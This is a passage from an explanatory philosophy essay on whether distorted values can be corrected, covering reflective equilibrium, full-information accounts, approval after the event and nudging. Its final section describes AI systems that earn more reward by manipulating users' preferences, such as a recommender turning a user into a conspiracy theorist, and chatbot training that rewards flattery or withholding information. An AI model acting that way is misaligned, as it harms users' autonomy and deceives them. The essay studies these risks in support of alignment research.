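The weight given to faithfulness can decide whether tainted initial judgements survive. Suppose Ines begins with mostly judgements in favour of wealth and a few in favour of usefulness. The table compares two positions she might reach. The scores are invented, and the weight not given to faithfulness is split equally between account and systematicity.

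| Final position | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total, if faithfulness has a weight of 0.1 | Total, if faithfulness has a weight of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines keeps her view of wealth | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.865 | 0.91 |
| Ines gives it up | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.895 | 0.73 |

Giving up her view of wealth would make her position simpler and more coherent, but the new position scores higher only if faithfulness has a weight of less than one seventh. Even a weight of zero might not remove the advertisements' influence, because her first theory would still have to fit the judgements she began with, and she would then adjust all her commitments to fit that theory. With a weight of zero, any equally simple and coherent outlook, even a stranger's, would also score as high as hers.

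When one source has shaped everything, changing the weights doesn't help much. Ines's commitments already match her theory and are the ones she started with, so account and faithfulness are both as high as they can be. Only a more systematic theory could score better. The score also depends on how many commitments a theory fails to fit, regardless of their source, so five judgements that repeat one advertisement count as five.

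Beisbart and colleagues call their model a simplified substitute for the real method, and built it mainly to show that the method can be made precise and consistent. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* later reported that simulation results depended heavily on details such as the weights and the number of sentences, and it drew no general conclusion about how well the models perform. The model therefore shows how distorted initial judgements can persist, but not how often this happens in people.

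### Coherent fictions

The philosopher Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that making beliefs more coherent doesn't justify them unless some were credible to begin with. He thought firm conviction gives a moral view no better status than fiction, and asked, "Is one coherent set of fictions supposed to be better than another?"

One reply comes from Scanlon, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the method as identifying considered judgements, learning more about them and perhaps modifying them. Brandt's objection therefore seems to apply mainly to a narrow equilibrium, in which the initial judgements hardly change. This reply works well if Ines had one stray judgement or a false belief, but it is weaker if her whole outlook came from advertisements, because she would use that outlook to assess everything she learned.

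Knight answers Brandt more directly, arguing that moral truth might depend on what people judge once they have removed the distortions from their thinking. Nobody can be sure that this theory is wrong, so a moral claim is slightly more likely to be true if it is someone's considered judgement. Knight admits that this evidence is weak, but thinks it can be decisive when there is no other evidence, and Brandt doesn't offer any observations that could settle what is right or wrong.

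Knight may be right that considered judgements have some credibility, but his argument gives the same small advantage to every judgement that passes the same tests. Ines's view of wealth and a monk's calm conclusion that wealth ruins lives both get it, so the argument can't help anyone choose between them.

The philosopher Peter Singer suspects that many moral intuitions come from discarded religions, warped ideas about sex, or customs that helped groups survive long ago. He suggests setting particular judgements aside and starting again from principles as close to self-evident as possible. Kauppinen and Hirvelä think this approach is even more likely to lead to abhorrent conclusions, because common sense can no longer correct the principles. Singer's approach also wouldn't help Ines in the third version, because the principle of visible prosperity seems self-evident to her.

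### Killing at random

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that someone could use reflective equilibrium flawlessly and still end up with unreasonable views. They imagine a person who calmly and confidently judges that morality requires people to occasionally kill at random. The judgement could pass Rawls's tests, and she could keep it by adjusting everything that conflicts with it. But a scientist who begins with baseless assumptions about fruit flies, they say, will have to correct them if she follows the best scientific methods. They conclude that only judgements with some justification should enter the process, and that the interesting question is what gives a judgement that justification.

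Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, reply that this makes reflection sound too easy. The person can't dismiss arguments against random killing just because she would like to keep her judgement. She has to answer them, and it is hard to think of even one argument for random killing whose premises all have some credibility. If the judgement survived a full wide equilibrium, she should be able to explain what everybody else had missed. Kauppinen and Hirvelä report a further reply from Yuri Cath, that the person would need a whole set of terrible judgements, not just one or a few, and probably some bad background theories too.

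These replies show that reflective equilibrium can probably correct an isolated terrible judgement, but they give much less reason to think it can correct an outlook that is distorted throughout. Rechnitzer and Schmidt acknowledge that their confidence depends on the moral commitments people actually have. Cath thinks that someone with enough bad starting points might be very wrong without being unreasonable. Cath may be right, since this person has done everything the method requires, but being reasonable in this sense gives nobody else a reason to rely on the person's conclusions.

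The comparison with science is not entirely fair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Knight also points out that a scientist who refuses to give up creationism can reach unreasonable conclusions while apparently following scientific procedure. But whatever the scientist believes, her flies may behave in ways she didn't expect. Ines can be surprised by an argument or a fact, but when she tests a principle of success against a new case, she judges the case from her own outlook.

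### Psychology, history and conversion

Knight thinks that wide reflection systematically challenges prejudice. Ines would have to find out what people in other societies think about success and try to explain why they disagree with her. She would also have to consider theories about how people's surroundings shape their beliefs. Critics such as Singer already rely on these theories. Knight argues that if the evidence supports the theories, people can use them in reflection to find their prejudices, and if it doesn't, the critics' objection loses much of its support.

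Psychology and history probably offer the best hope of correcting an outlook that came from one source. Advertisers shaped Ines's idea of success, but they had little reason to shape her beliefs about memory experiments, or about what her grandmother's generation thought of people who showed off their houses, so she can learn these facts from outside that outlook. But those facts don't determine what she will conclude. Kauppinen and Hirvelä point out that nobody can dismiss an influence as irrelevant to moral truth without making some moral assumptions. For example, evolution may have caused people to think that their relatives' survival is good, but it probably *is* good. Ines could likewise say that advertisements caused her to think wealth is good, but that it probably is.

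Ines also has to avoid counting the same support twice. Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, proposed an "independence constraint". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means that the judgements supporting a person's background theories must not be the same ones that support her moral principles. If Ines believes that people naturally compete for status only because she has already judged that status makes a life successful, her theory of human nature adds nothing to the case for her principle.

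The constraint doesn't rule out judgements that share a source. Suppose Ines has never connected her views about success with her belief that everyone is happier in a bigger house. Because these are different judgements, the constraint lets her use one to support a principle and the other to support a background theory. But if both came from the same advertisements, her principle and theory would be no more independent than two newspapers that printed the same press release. She needs judgements that differ in origin as well as content.

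Michael DePaul defends a version of the method that allows much larger changes. On what he calls the conservative interpretation, people only remove conflicts among their beliefs, and how strongly they held each belief at the start determines which ones they give up. He objects that this assumes people already have as much of the moral truth as they will ever get. On his radical interpretation, arguments or experiences may lead someone to abandon her initial judgements altogether, as she might after reading Marx or Nietzsche.

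Knight adopts a more demanding form of the radical version, in which people should seek out whatever available experiences could offset the biases in their upbringing. A white middle-class man, for instance, might watch a film about the daily lives of black working-class women. The film needn't contain any philosophy, because the experiences it is meant to offset didn't either. Ines might spend a month helping the nurse on her rounds.

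This could correct distortions that an afternoon of argument would not, but an experience can also mislead. A month with a charismatic preacher might change Ines's outlook just as completely as a month with the nurse. DePaul excludes experiences that corrupt a person's judgement, but Ines may be unable to tell in advance which ones those are. Her distorted outlook may also prevent her from seeing which experiences she needs to correct it, since a person who thinks nurses deserve pity is unlikely to look to one for moral instruction. Knight accepts that some prejudices may survive the fullest reflection, and argues that every other method of moral justification has the same limitation.

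### Does the method settle anything?

McPherson (2015), in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, argues roughly that reflective equilibrium may look less like a method than a recommendation to think about everything if it can include psychology, history, films and all reasonable arguments. One of his examples is Joshua Greene's argument that deontological judgements, such as that it is wrong to kill one person to save five, are rationalisations of emotional reactions. McPherson thinks the argument fails but is reasonable enough to deserve consideration. Someone seeking a wide equilibrium must therefore consider whether to set those judgements aside, but McPherson says the method can include such disputes without settling them.

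Scanlon largely accepts this description but doesn't think it makes the method empty. He compares wide reflection to a level playing field on which all judgements and principles compete. That rules out deciding in advance that any class of judgements is justified or should be excluded.

McPherson replies that under this arrangement, how much anything counts still depends on the person's own psychology. He imagines Joe, who responds to a conflict among his judgements about capital punishment by forming a new belief about the value of art, and approves of this on reflection. The method seems to allow it, although Joe's reasoning is plainly bad. McPherson also argues that the order in which someone encounters the arguments may affect what she ends up believing, as the order of cases affected the philosophers' judgements in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment. If so, there may be no single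 answer to what Ines would believe in wide equilibrium.

One possible repair is to make the standards objective. Kauppinen and Hirvelä suggest counting a judgement as considered only if it was formed in a way that is generally reliable, whether or not the person thinks so. That would exclude Joe's odd habits of revision if the standards covered revision too, and it would probably exclude what Ines learned from the advertisements. But Ines could then wrongly believe that she was following the method. McPherson's objection to a similar proposal is that nearly everyone already agrees that people should start from reasonable judgements and revise them reasonably, but they disagree about what is reasonable.

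McPherson is right that the method leaves the weighing of evidence to the person who uses it, but the charge of "irrelevance" still seems too strong. In the first two versions of her story, Ines corrected her view because the method required her to consider things she would otherwise have ignored, such as the conflict with her judgement about the nurse, or the way her neighbours had acquired their houses. Most people never make such comparisons. The charge is most serious when one source has shaped everything, because Ines's standards for weighing the evidence then need correcting too.

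### Filtering before or during reflection

Kelly and McGrath want to keep out bad judgements before reflection begins. Rechnitzer and Schmidt would call this a strong filter, because it admits only judgements that people have positive reasons to accept. Rawls's requirements of calm, confidence and impartiality form a weak filter, meant only to remove obvious sources of error. Rechnitzer and Schmidt reject both filters and think people should admit doubtful judgements and assess them during reflection.

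Rechnitzer and Schmidt accept that a weak filter has some merit, since it saves time and reduces the risk that biased judgements will mislead someone. But it can also exclude judgements she needs. Somebody who has suffered discrimination has a personal interest in ending it, and she may be angry, but her judgement that people are treating her unfairly should surely count. A filter for confidence would also have discarded early, hesitant doubts about whether homosexuality was a sin. They still treat anger, self-interest and hesitation as reasons to examine a judgement more closely.

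Knight has another argument against filtering for confidence. Suppose two principles give different verdicts on ten cases. Someone agrees with the first principle about all ten, though without much confidence. She is completely confident of the second principle's verdict on one case and has no confidence in its other nine verdicts. If she discards every hesitant judgement at the start, only the confident one remains, and it favours the second principle. Knight thinks she should weigh all ten hesitant judgements against the confident one, since together they might outweigh it.

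The argument is strong if the ten judgements are independent. If they all came from one persuasive lecture, they should count for little more than a single hesitant judgement. Neither filtering by confidence nor counting the judgements can reveal this, so the person has to ask where they came from whether or not she uses a filter. This is easier during reflection, when she can compare her judgements and notice which ones depend on each other.

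Rechnitzer and Schmidt say that reflection can achieve everything a filter would, because people can consider the arguments for the filter as they reflect. This assumes that they will give those arguments enough weight. Without a filter, the judgements it would have removed can influence whether people find anything wrong with those judgements. In the third version of Ines's story, she would probably find nothing wrong with hers for this reason. A filter would prevent this only if someone else designed it, or if Ines could design it without relying on her view of wealth.

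She could avoid choosing between the two approaches by reflecting twice, first with everything she believes about success and then without whatever she thinks the advertisements might have taught her. If she reached the same conclusion both times, it wouldn't matter much whether the suspect judgements were sound. If the conclusions differed, she would know that her view of wealth depended on those judgements. In the first two versions of her story, she would still have plenty to work with the second time. In the third, she would have almost no judgements about success left. Or, if she failed to recognise what the advertisements had taught her, she would leave out too little and reach the same conclusion again.

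## Would fuller information or later approval show what a person values?

If Ines can't correct her view of wealth by checking it against her other judgements, perhaps she can by learning more facts. On a full-information account, a person's good or true values are what she would want if she were fully informed and reasoning well. Doctors use a rough version of this when they ask what an unconscious patient would choose if she understood the treatment. We could also wait and see whether a person approves of how things turned out.

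### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Richard Brandt, who compared coherent moral beliefs to coherent fictions, wanted to test desires against facts, using a method he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as she can, at the times when they could affect what she wants. Nobody may praise her, reward her or tell her what is good, because Brandt wanted only the facts to influence her. He considered a desire rational if it would survive this process, and otherwise irrational.

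Brandt based the idea on the psychology of conditioning. If Ines wants a big house because advertisements always showed one surrounded by admiring people, the desire should weaken as she repeatedly pictures the house without the admiration. She might imagine the repayments, the empty bedrooms, and the visitors who stop noticing the place after a month. Brandt expected the treatment to remove four kinds of desire:

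- desires that depend on false beliefs, such as wanting to be a barrister because barristers spend all day making speeches
- desires that parents, schools or the media instilled, and that the person's own experience would not have produced
- desires and aversions that generalise from an unusual case, such as a fear of all dogs after one bite
- desires that early deprivation exaggerated, such as a craving for money in someone who grew up poor.

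One problem with the test is that a desire can pass it just because it is deeply ingrained. Brandt accepted that a desire counts as rational if it would never fade, however the person acquired it. Ines's desire is therefore more likely to pass after thirty years of advertisements than after one summer of them. Vivid facts can also remove a desire that has nothing wrong with it. The philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out that if he dwelt on what happens to food inside people, he might no longer want to eat in company, but this wouldn't show that his wish to dine with friends was irrational.

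David Velleman objected in 1988 that there is no single most vivid way to present a fact. Ines could read a table of household debts, watch a film about a family losing their home, or walk round the house on a sunny afternoon. All three could be accurate and still leave her wanting different things. Philosophers' answers about the trolley and the disease changed with order and wording, so people's desires probably do too.

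### Railton's adviser

The philosopher Peter Railton asks what an informed version of a person would recommend. In a description quoted in Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, he imagines giving an ordinary person, A, full factual information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. The improved person, A+, then says what he would want A to want.

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) gives the example of Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for milk because it reminds him of home. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead. According to Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Railton calls such things a person's objective interests and thinks that natural facts make them good for that person, regardless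 of anyone's opinion.

Railton asks what the adviser wants *for* the ordinary person because the adviser's own needs are different. A fully informed Ines would already know accounting, so she would have no use for an evening class in it, but she might well want the real Ines to take one.

Lonnie's case is easy because he and his adviser both want him to feel better, and they disagree only about how. Ines's adviser would have to decide whether being admired for a house is worth wanting at all. The adviser would know how much admiration the house would bring and how Ines would feel about it at fifty and at seventy. If those facts don't settle the question, the adviser has to rely on whatever standards she kept from the ordinary Ines, which may have come from the advertisers.

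### Too much for one person to know

To compare all the lives open to Ines, her adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this makes the approach unworkable because some experiences depend on ignorance. An Amish woman who knows little of any other way of living experiences her community differently from somebody who remembers years in a large city. An adviser who remembers everything therefore can't know what the Amish woman's life is like for her.

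The adviser could instead live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But she would then remember loving things in one life that she despised in another, and it isn't clear that she could combine these reactions into one verdict. Sobel also suggests that someone with this much knowledge might regard an ordinary life much as we regard life after a severe brain injury, and might even conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

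Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that gaining all this information could turn the adviser into a different person. How people experience something depends on their character. A shy man can't discover what parties are like for a sociable man just by going to more of them. To appreciate every possible life, Ines's adviser would need traits Ines lacks and would have to lose some that Ines has. Ines could then reasonably ask why such a different person's wishes should be evidence of her own values.

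These objections are much weaker against a modest adviser. Lonnie only needs someone who knows about dehydration, and Ines could learn a lot from someone who had lived in both a big house and a small flat. But a modest adviser can only say what Ines would want if she knew a few more facts, and learning more after that might change what she would want again.

Even a perfect adviser might recommend a desire that Ines has no good way of acquiring. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the adviser can't want a person to have a desire that would be irrational for her, so the account has to specify how she could rationally acquire it. Suppose the adviser thinks Ines would be happier if she wanted a flat. A hypnotist could make her want one without giving her a reason to want it.

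### Desires that survive the facts

Some of the most worrying desires don't depend on ignorance. The philosopher Anita Superson argues in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005) that the usual tests, which require full information and the absence of psychosis, fail to exclude desires deformed by oppression, such as some women's slavish desires. The Deferential Wife, who gladly ranks her husband's interests above her own, may know how other couples live, what she gave up by moving for his career, and how her town brought up its girls. But if she interprets all these facts on the assumption that her interests matter less than his, they won't persuade her otherwise.

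Superson proposes an extra condition, inspired by Kant. A deformed desire has features that would make it irrational to adopt for someone who appreciated that she was worth as much as anyone else. This seems to exclude the wife's desire, but the test no longer just predicts what she would want if she knew more, because it now relies partly on a belief in equal worth that she may not share. That belief is surely correct, so the new test may be a better guide to what is good for her, but it is a worse guide to what she values. It is also unlikely to help with Ines, who can want a big house while thinking that she is everyone's equal.

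### Where the acceptance came from

Someone who doubts the wife's contentment could ask who produced it, instead of whether it would survive more facts. *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (Williams, 2005) proposes a test of this sort for governments, called the critical theory principle. If a coercive power has produced people's acceptance of a justification for that power, their acceptance does not support the justification. A king whose schools teach every child that he rules by right can't defend his rule by pointing out how many adults believe it.

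Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, interprets the principle as a test for circular belief. The king's subjects believe he rules justly because their teachers told them so. But the teachers' authority comes from the king, so it depends on his right to rule. If the subjects look for an independent reason to trust the teachers, they find none. They can also see why a king would want this lesson taught whether or not it was true. Geography lessons are different because pupils can check a map against the coast, and the school has no obvious motive to lie about it.

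A test by information alone can give a different result. One of the king's subjects might learn exactly how the schools shaped her and remain loyal because she has come to love the monarchy. Her loyalty would have survived the facts, so on a full-information account it would show what she values. On Williams's principle, it still wouldn't count in the king's favour if his power produced it. Both results can be right, because she can really value the monarchy without that being evidence that the king ought to rule.

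Aytac describes a case where the principle seems to give the wrong answer. A ruler discriminates against one group, the outsiders. This gives everyone else, the insiders, a strong sense of shared identity with her, and they accept her rule only for that reason. Her coercive power has produced their acceptance, so the principle implies that she dominates them. Aytac thinks the ruler coerces only the outsiders. Similarly, a police officer who arrests an attacker may make the neighbours feel safe, or even careless, but hasn't coerced them. Aytac would therefore discount people's acceptance only if the power that produced it is also exercised over them, directly or indirectly.

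This fix is reasonable for deciding whom the ruler dominates, but the original principle is better for deciding what the insiders' acceptance is evidence of. They would accept the ruler whether she governed well or badly, so their acceptance is very little evidence that she governs well, even though nobody forced them to accept her.

The principle can also discount too much. Williams says the difficulty is deciding when coercive power has "produced" an acceptance in the relevant sense. Compulsory schooling, for example, helps to produce adults who approve of compulsory schooling. Their approval should count for something if school taught them to read and think and they then found the arguments for compulsory schooling convincing, but for much less if school produced that approval by punishing every pupil who complained.

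The principle also doesn't cover influence without coercion. Car companies never forced Ines to watch their advertisements. She has other reasons to distrust what they taught her, but discounting her admiration for wealth wouldn't show what she would have valued without the advertisements.

### Approval after the event

People sometimes defend an influence by saying that the person will be grateful for it later. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, discusses a standard of this kind for nudges, which steer people's choices without taking any options away. Common examples are reminders, warnings and default settings. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler say that nudges should make people better off, as judged by themselves.

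In many cases this standard is easy to apply. Luke has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medicine, so his doctor sends him reminders by text. Ted wishes he had never started smoking, and finally stops because he can't bear the pictures on the cigarette packets. Both men wanted the result beforehand and are glad of it afterwards. The economist Robert Sugden doubted that people commonly admit to problems of self-control like Ted's, but when Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, 70 per cent said they had one. Sunstein acknowledges that this was only a quick survey, but it suggests Ted is fairly typical.

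A person's approval is a much less helpful standard when the nudge creates the preference. In one example, Mary prefers whichever health plan she is automatically enrolled in, whether it is cheap with limited cover or expensive with generous cover, and doesn't want to switch. Sunstein admits that her approval doesn't settle which plan should be the default. It can only rule out plans she would dislike, so whoever sets the default also has to consider her welfare directly, or find out what informed people choose when there is no default.

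Larger decisions raise the same problem. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that the standard gives no unique answer about life-changing experiences, because people might be happy with their choice either way. For example, Ines's firm might enrol her by default in a year's placement at a village clinic, which she could cancel with one phone call. She now values wealth and would rather stay in the office. If she goes, she will come to value being useful and will be glad she went. If she stays, her values won't change and she will be glad she stayed.

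| | Judged by her present values | Judged by the values the clinic would give her |
|---|---|---|
| She stays in the office | Approves | Disapproves |
| She goes to the clinic | Disapproves | Approves |

She will favour staying if the firm asks her beforehand, and whatever she did if it asks her afterwards. Requiring her approval at both times would rule out the placement, but it would also rule out any other change of values that she didn't already want, including many that come from a good education.

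The table would be the same if Ines had started out valuing usefulness and the firm had sent her to sell penthouses for a year. We therefore can't tell from her approval whether her values were improved or corrupted. Sunstein is uneasy about this too, and recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother.

Ines would probably be glad afterwards whether or not the year had been good for her, so her gladness would be very little evidence that it had been. Regret would be much stronger evidence that it had not, because the year would have encouraged her to approve of it. If she came home from the clinic wishing she had never gone, the firm should take that seriously.

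Later approval can be misleading even when it comes from love. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, adapts an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. Waiting three months would avoid that risk. If she doesn't wait, she will later be glad she didn't, because she will love that particular child and won't wish she had had a different one. But that later gladness is a bad reason for not waiting.

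### Choosing for several selves

Pettigrew tries to settle such conflicts by asking how strongly each self cares. On his view, a person making a decision acts on behalf of all her past, present and future selves. Each self places some value on each possible life. She gives each self a weight, multiplies that self's values by its weight, and adds up the results for each life.

He illustrates this with two people deciding whether to adopt a child. Each gives their present self three quarters of the weight and their future self one quarter. If they remain child-free, their values won't change.

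| | Value now of a child-free life | Value now of life as a parent | Value of life as a parent after adopting | Weighted value of a child-free life | Weighted value of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | 12 | 8 | 128 | 12 | 38 |
| Unhappy parent | 120 | 128 | 12 | 120 | 99 |

The happy parent's figure of 38 is three quarters of 8 plus one quarter of 128. Pettigrew thinks the government could legitimately nudge the person to adopt in this case, although the person would currently prefer not to.

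The case of the unhappy parent shows why approval at both times isn't enough. This person slightly prefers parenthood now. After adopting, they would value life as a parent at only 12, but a child-free life even less, at 8. They would therefore approve of a nudge towards adoption both before and after it, yet be left with a life they hardly valued. Pettigrew's sum counts against the nudge, which seems right.

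Pettigrew's approach is less convincing when the influence itself produces the large numbers in the sum. In the first case, the person would have to give their present self about 97 per cent of the weight before the sum favoured staying child-free. If the dean's brainwashers made Beth love her new life intensely enough, a similar sum would favour brainwashing her. Pettigrew offers some protection by allowing people to give little weight to a future self whose values seem alien to them, and none to one whose values they find morally abhorrent. The old Beth might have given her future self little weight for the first reason. But Pettigrew also recognises that many people have never decided how much weight to give their future selves, and if someone else sets the weights for them, that person may also be choosing the result.

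*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* instead holds that what counts is how a person feels about a life while she is leading it, not how she would have felt about it if she had never led it. On this view, the happy parent should compare 12 with 128, and the unhappy parent should compare 120 with 12. The verdicts are the same as Pettigrew's, but Beth's attitudes before the brainwashing would no longer count in judging the life the brainwashers planned for her.

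### Looking for a preference underneath

When a person's preferences conflict, many economists who study people's mistakes try to identify her true preference instead of choosing between the conflicting ones. They treat some of her inconsistent choices as errors and try to work out what she would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning power and perfect self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method models a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They think psychology gives little support to this model, since rational choices need explaining just as much as irrational ones do.

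It can also be hard to tell which choice was the error. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Students who simply made the choice had a median valuation of $3.12 for the mug. Those who were given the mug first and asked whether they would sell it back had a median valuation of $7.12. Being told that the mug is already yours seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but this doesn't show whether $7.12 was too high or $3.12 was too low.

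Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is more prominent on the counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If that information doesn't determine which is better overall, SuperReasoner may still feel drawn to whichever is more prominent, and he makes no reasoning error by choosing it. Correcting all of Joe's errors might therefore reveal no hidden preference. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, also argues that appealing to purified preferences, those people would have once their errors were corrected, is inconsistent with behavioural economists' own finding that people have no stable ranking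 of their options.

Purifying a preference also requires deciding what counts as an error. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200. She would get more happiness from the extra £60 when she is old and poorer, but she cares much less about her future self than about her present one. Her purified preference may be to pay more if that attitude is irrational, but if it is permissible, she may already be doing what she truly prefers. Experts disagree about whether it is irrational, so an economist who purifies her preference might just be replacing her opinion on that question with his own.

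These criticisms don't apply to every correction. Infante and colleagues accept that when companies sell exactly the same energy at different prices, a customer who pays more than she needs to has probably made a mistake. Ines may have made a similar mistake if she wants the house only to impress colleagues who don't care about houses.

But Ines might know all the relevant facts and still lean towards her cousin's life after visiting him, and towards her old schoolteacher's after visiting the teacher. She may then have no settled preference to uncover. To describe her values accurately, an interviewer should record that she is undecided.

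## What happens when a system learns from judgements it has helped to shape?

An interviewer can record that Ines is undecided, but a video app that she opens every evening has to show her something. Suppose it shows her a tour of an expensive house, she watches to the end, and it shows her more tours. The app is a recommender system, software that chooses what each person sees by predicting what they will click on, watch or rate highly. Many chatbots also learn from people's ratings of their answers. Both kinds of system infer what people want from their responses and act on it, which affects the later responses that the systems learn from. If the tours gradually make Ines fonder of tours, the app will collect a growing amount of accurate evidence that she likes them.

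### Scoring better by changing a preference

Suppose the app shows Ines one film each evening, which she rates out of ten, and its designers train it to maximise the total of her ratings. At first she gives films about teachers and nurses a 6 and house tours a 4. After ten evenings of tours she comes to love them and gives them a 9 from then on. The numbers are invented.

Over 30 evenings, the films about teachers and nurses would earn 30 × 6 = 180 points. The tours would earn (10 × 4) + (20 × 9) = 220, pulling ahead on the 17th evening. An app trained on monthly totals would therefore tend to settle on tours, even if nobody at the company meant to change anyone's taste.

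The designers might not notice, because Ines's ratings would rise to 9, as they might if the app had discovered something she had always liked. Her early ratings could help distinguish these cases, since someone who had always loved tours would probably have given them 9 on the first evening.

### A model with changing preferences

Most methods of training AI systems to do what people want assume that people's preferences stay fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this assumption. In the standard model, known as a Markov decision process, a system in situation s takes an action a, which leads to a new situation s′ and earns a reward. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her evaluations. The system's action can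 change both the situation and the person:

probability of the next situation and cognitive state = T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

reward = R_θ(s, a, s′)

Because each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ, the same tour can be worth 4 to Ines in June and 9 in July. If one plan were best by every reward function she could come to have, the system could follow it. Often no such plan exists, so somebody has to decide which evaluations count. The table applies three possible standards to Ines's month.

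| What the app shows | Judged by her preferences each evening | Judged by her initial preferences | Judged by her final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films about teachers and nurses | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| House tours | 220 | 120 | 270 |

Judging each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment seems natural, and Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on long-run engagement implicitly do this. In their example, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. He would rate the first exposure at −100, but once it has changed him he rates each further one at +100. By the third step, the total reward from influencing him is higher than from leaving him alone. They also prove a result for simple cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the average reward available after the change is higher than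 the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do better by causing the change.

Judging the system by the person's final preferences encourages influence even more, because the person's earlier objections don't count at all. In Bob's case, the system would do best by manipulating him even if it planned only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues think chatbots are usually trained by something like this standard. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a chatbot's answers after reading them, and developers train it to produce the kind those people prefer. Training can then reward flattering people or hiding information from them as much as it rewards helping them.

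Judging a system by the person's initial preferences gives the right answer in Ines's case, if she is better off with her old taste. But it would hold Bob to his conspiracy theories if he already believed them when the system learned his preferences. If he later began to doubt them, the system would do best by this standard if it drew him back. The standard does not always discourage influence, either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

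Carroll and colleagues consider five more standards.

| What counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The preferences the person would have had if the system had done nothing | The system can't help her to improve on those preferences, and may still gain by influencing her |
| Her current preferences, provided they develop just as they would have without the system | In most of the examples, only doing nothing is allowed |
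| Her reaction to the very next step | The system is less capable, and may use clickbait that she later resents |
| One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it, and satisfying those preferences may lead her to abandon them |
| Every set of preferences she could come to have, each of which must rate the plan at least as highly as doing nothing | Often only doing nothing passes |

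The last standard, their own proposal, also rules out a plan if another permitted plan is better by some of these preferences and worse by none. They admit that it is very cautious, but it can also be too permissive. If Ines would rather watch either kind of film than have no app, a month of tours is better than doing nothing by both her initial and her later preferences. The other films are better still by her initial preferences, but the tours are better by her later ones, so neither plan rules out the other. The standard therefore allows the app to change her taste, and protects her only from being worse off than she would be without the app.

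We can't tell from the mathematics alone which standard is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob's numbers could also describe a change that most people would welcome, just as Ines's approval looked the same whether her firm sent her to a clinic or to sell penthouses. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to treat changing preferences.

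### Can an influence approve itself?

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will change people's preferences and propose limits on how they do it. Under one limit, which they call reflective endorsement, a person judging by the preferences she has at some final time T must not be too dissatisfied with how things went up to then, compared with readily available alternatives.

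On its own, this test can pass an influence because of approval that the influence produced, which is often a problem with relying on later approval. Ines would be glad of the month of tours, and Bob would be glad of the conspiracies. The test would detect only influences that people come to regret, such as the one that made Derek a poet.

Besides this test, Kanwal and Tran require that the system keep conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper values within a set limit, and that it leave more of her options open when it is unsure what she wants. Two further limits bear more directly on whether an influence can produce its own approval. One is that the system must not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences. This would probably protect Bob, since conspiracy theories are mostly false, but not Ines, who can learn to love house tours without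 believing anything untrue.

The other limit restricts how far and how fast the system may move Ines's preferences, compared with a baseline such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. This could stop the app from transforming her taste in ten evenings. But it restricts good and bad changes alike, and Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. They also leave others to choose the baseline and the size of the limits.

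Another problem with their formula is that it compares the person's *average* expected preferences with and without the system. Suppose Ines is exactly undecided between wealth and usefulness, and the app amplifies whichever film she happens to click on first. She is equally likely to end up devoted to wealth or to usefulness, and would approve afterwards either way. Her average preferences haven't moved, so the app stays within the limit even though it is certain to change her a great deal. Comparing the whole range of possible outcomes would fix this, and Kanwal and Tran could easily adopt that version, since they describe their proposal as a sketch.

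### Which changes should a system serve?

These standards treat all changes of preference much the same, but people change for different reasons. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) mentions learning, reflection, adaptation to limited options, drift, and deliberate choice, such as taking up an art to appreciate it better. When people change by learning or reflecting, an AI system can aim at what they would want if they knew more or thought harder. If Ines would stop enjoying the tours once she learned that most of the owners were deep in debt, the system could take that into account.

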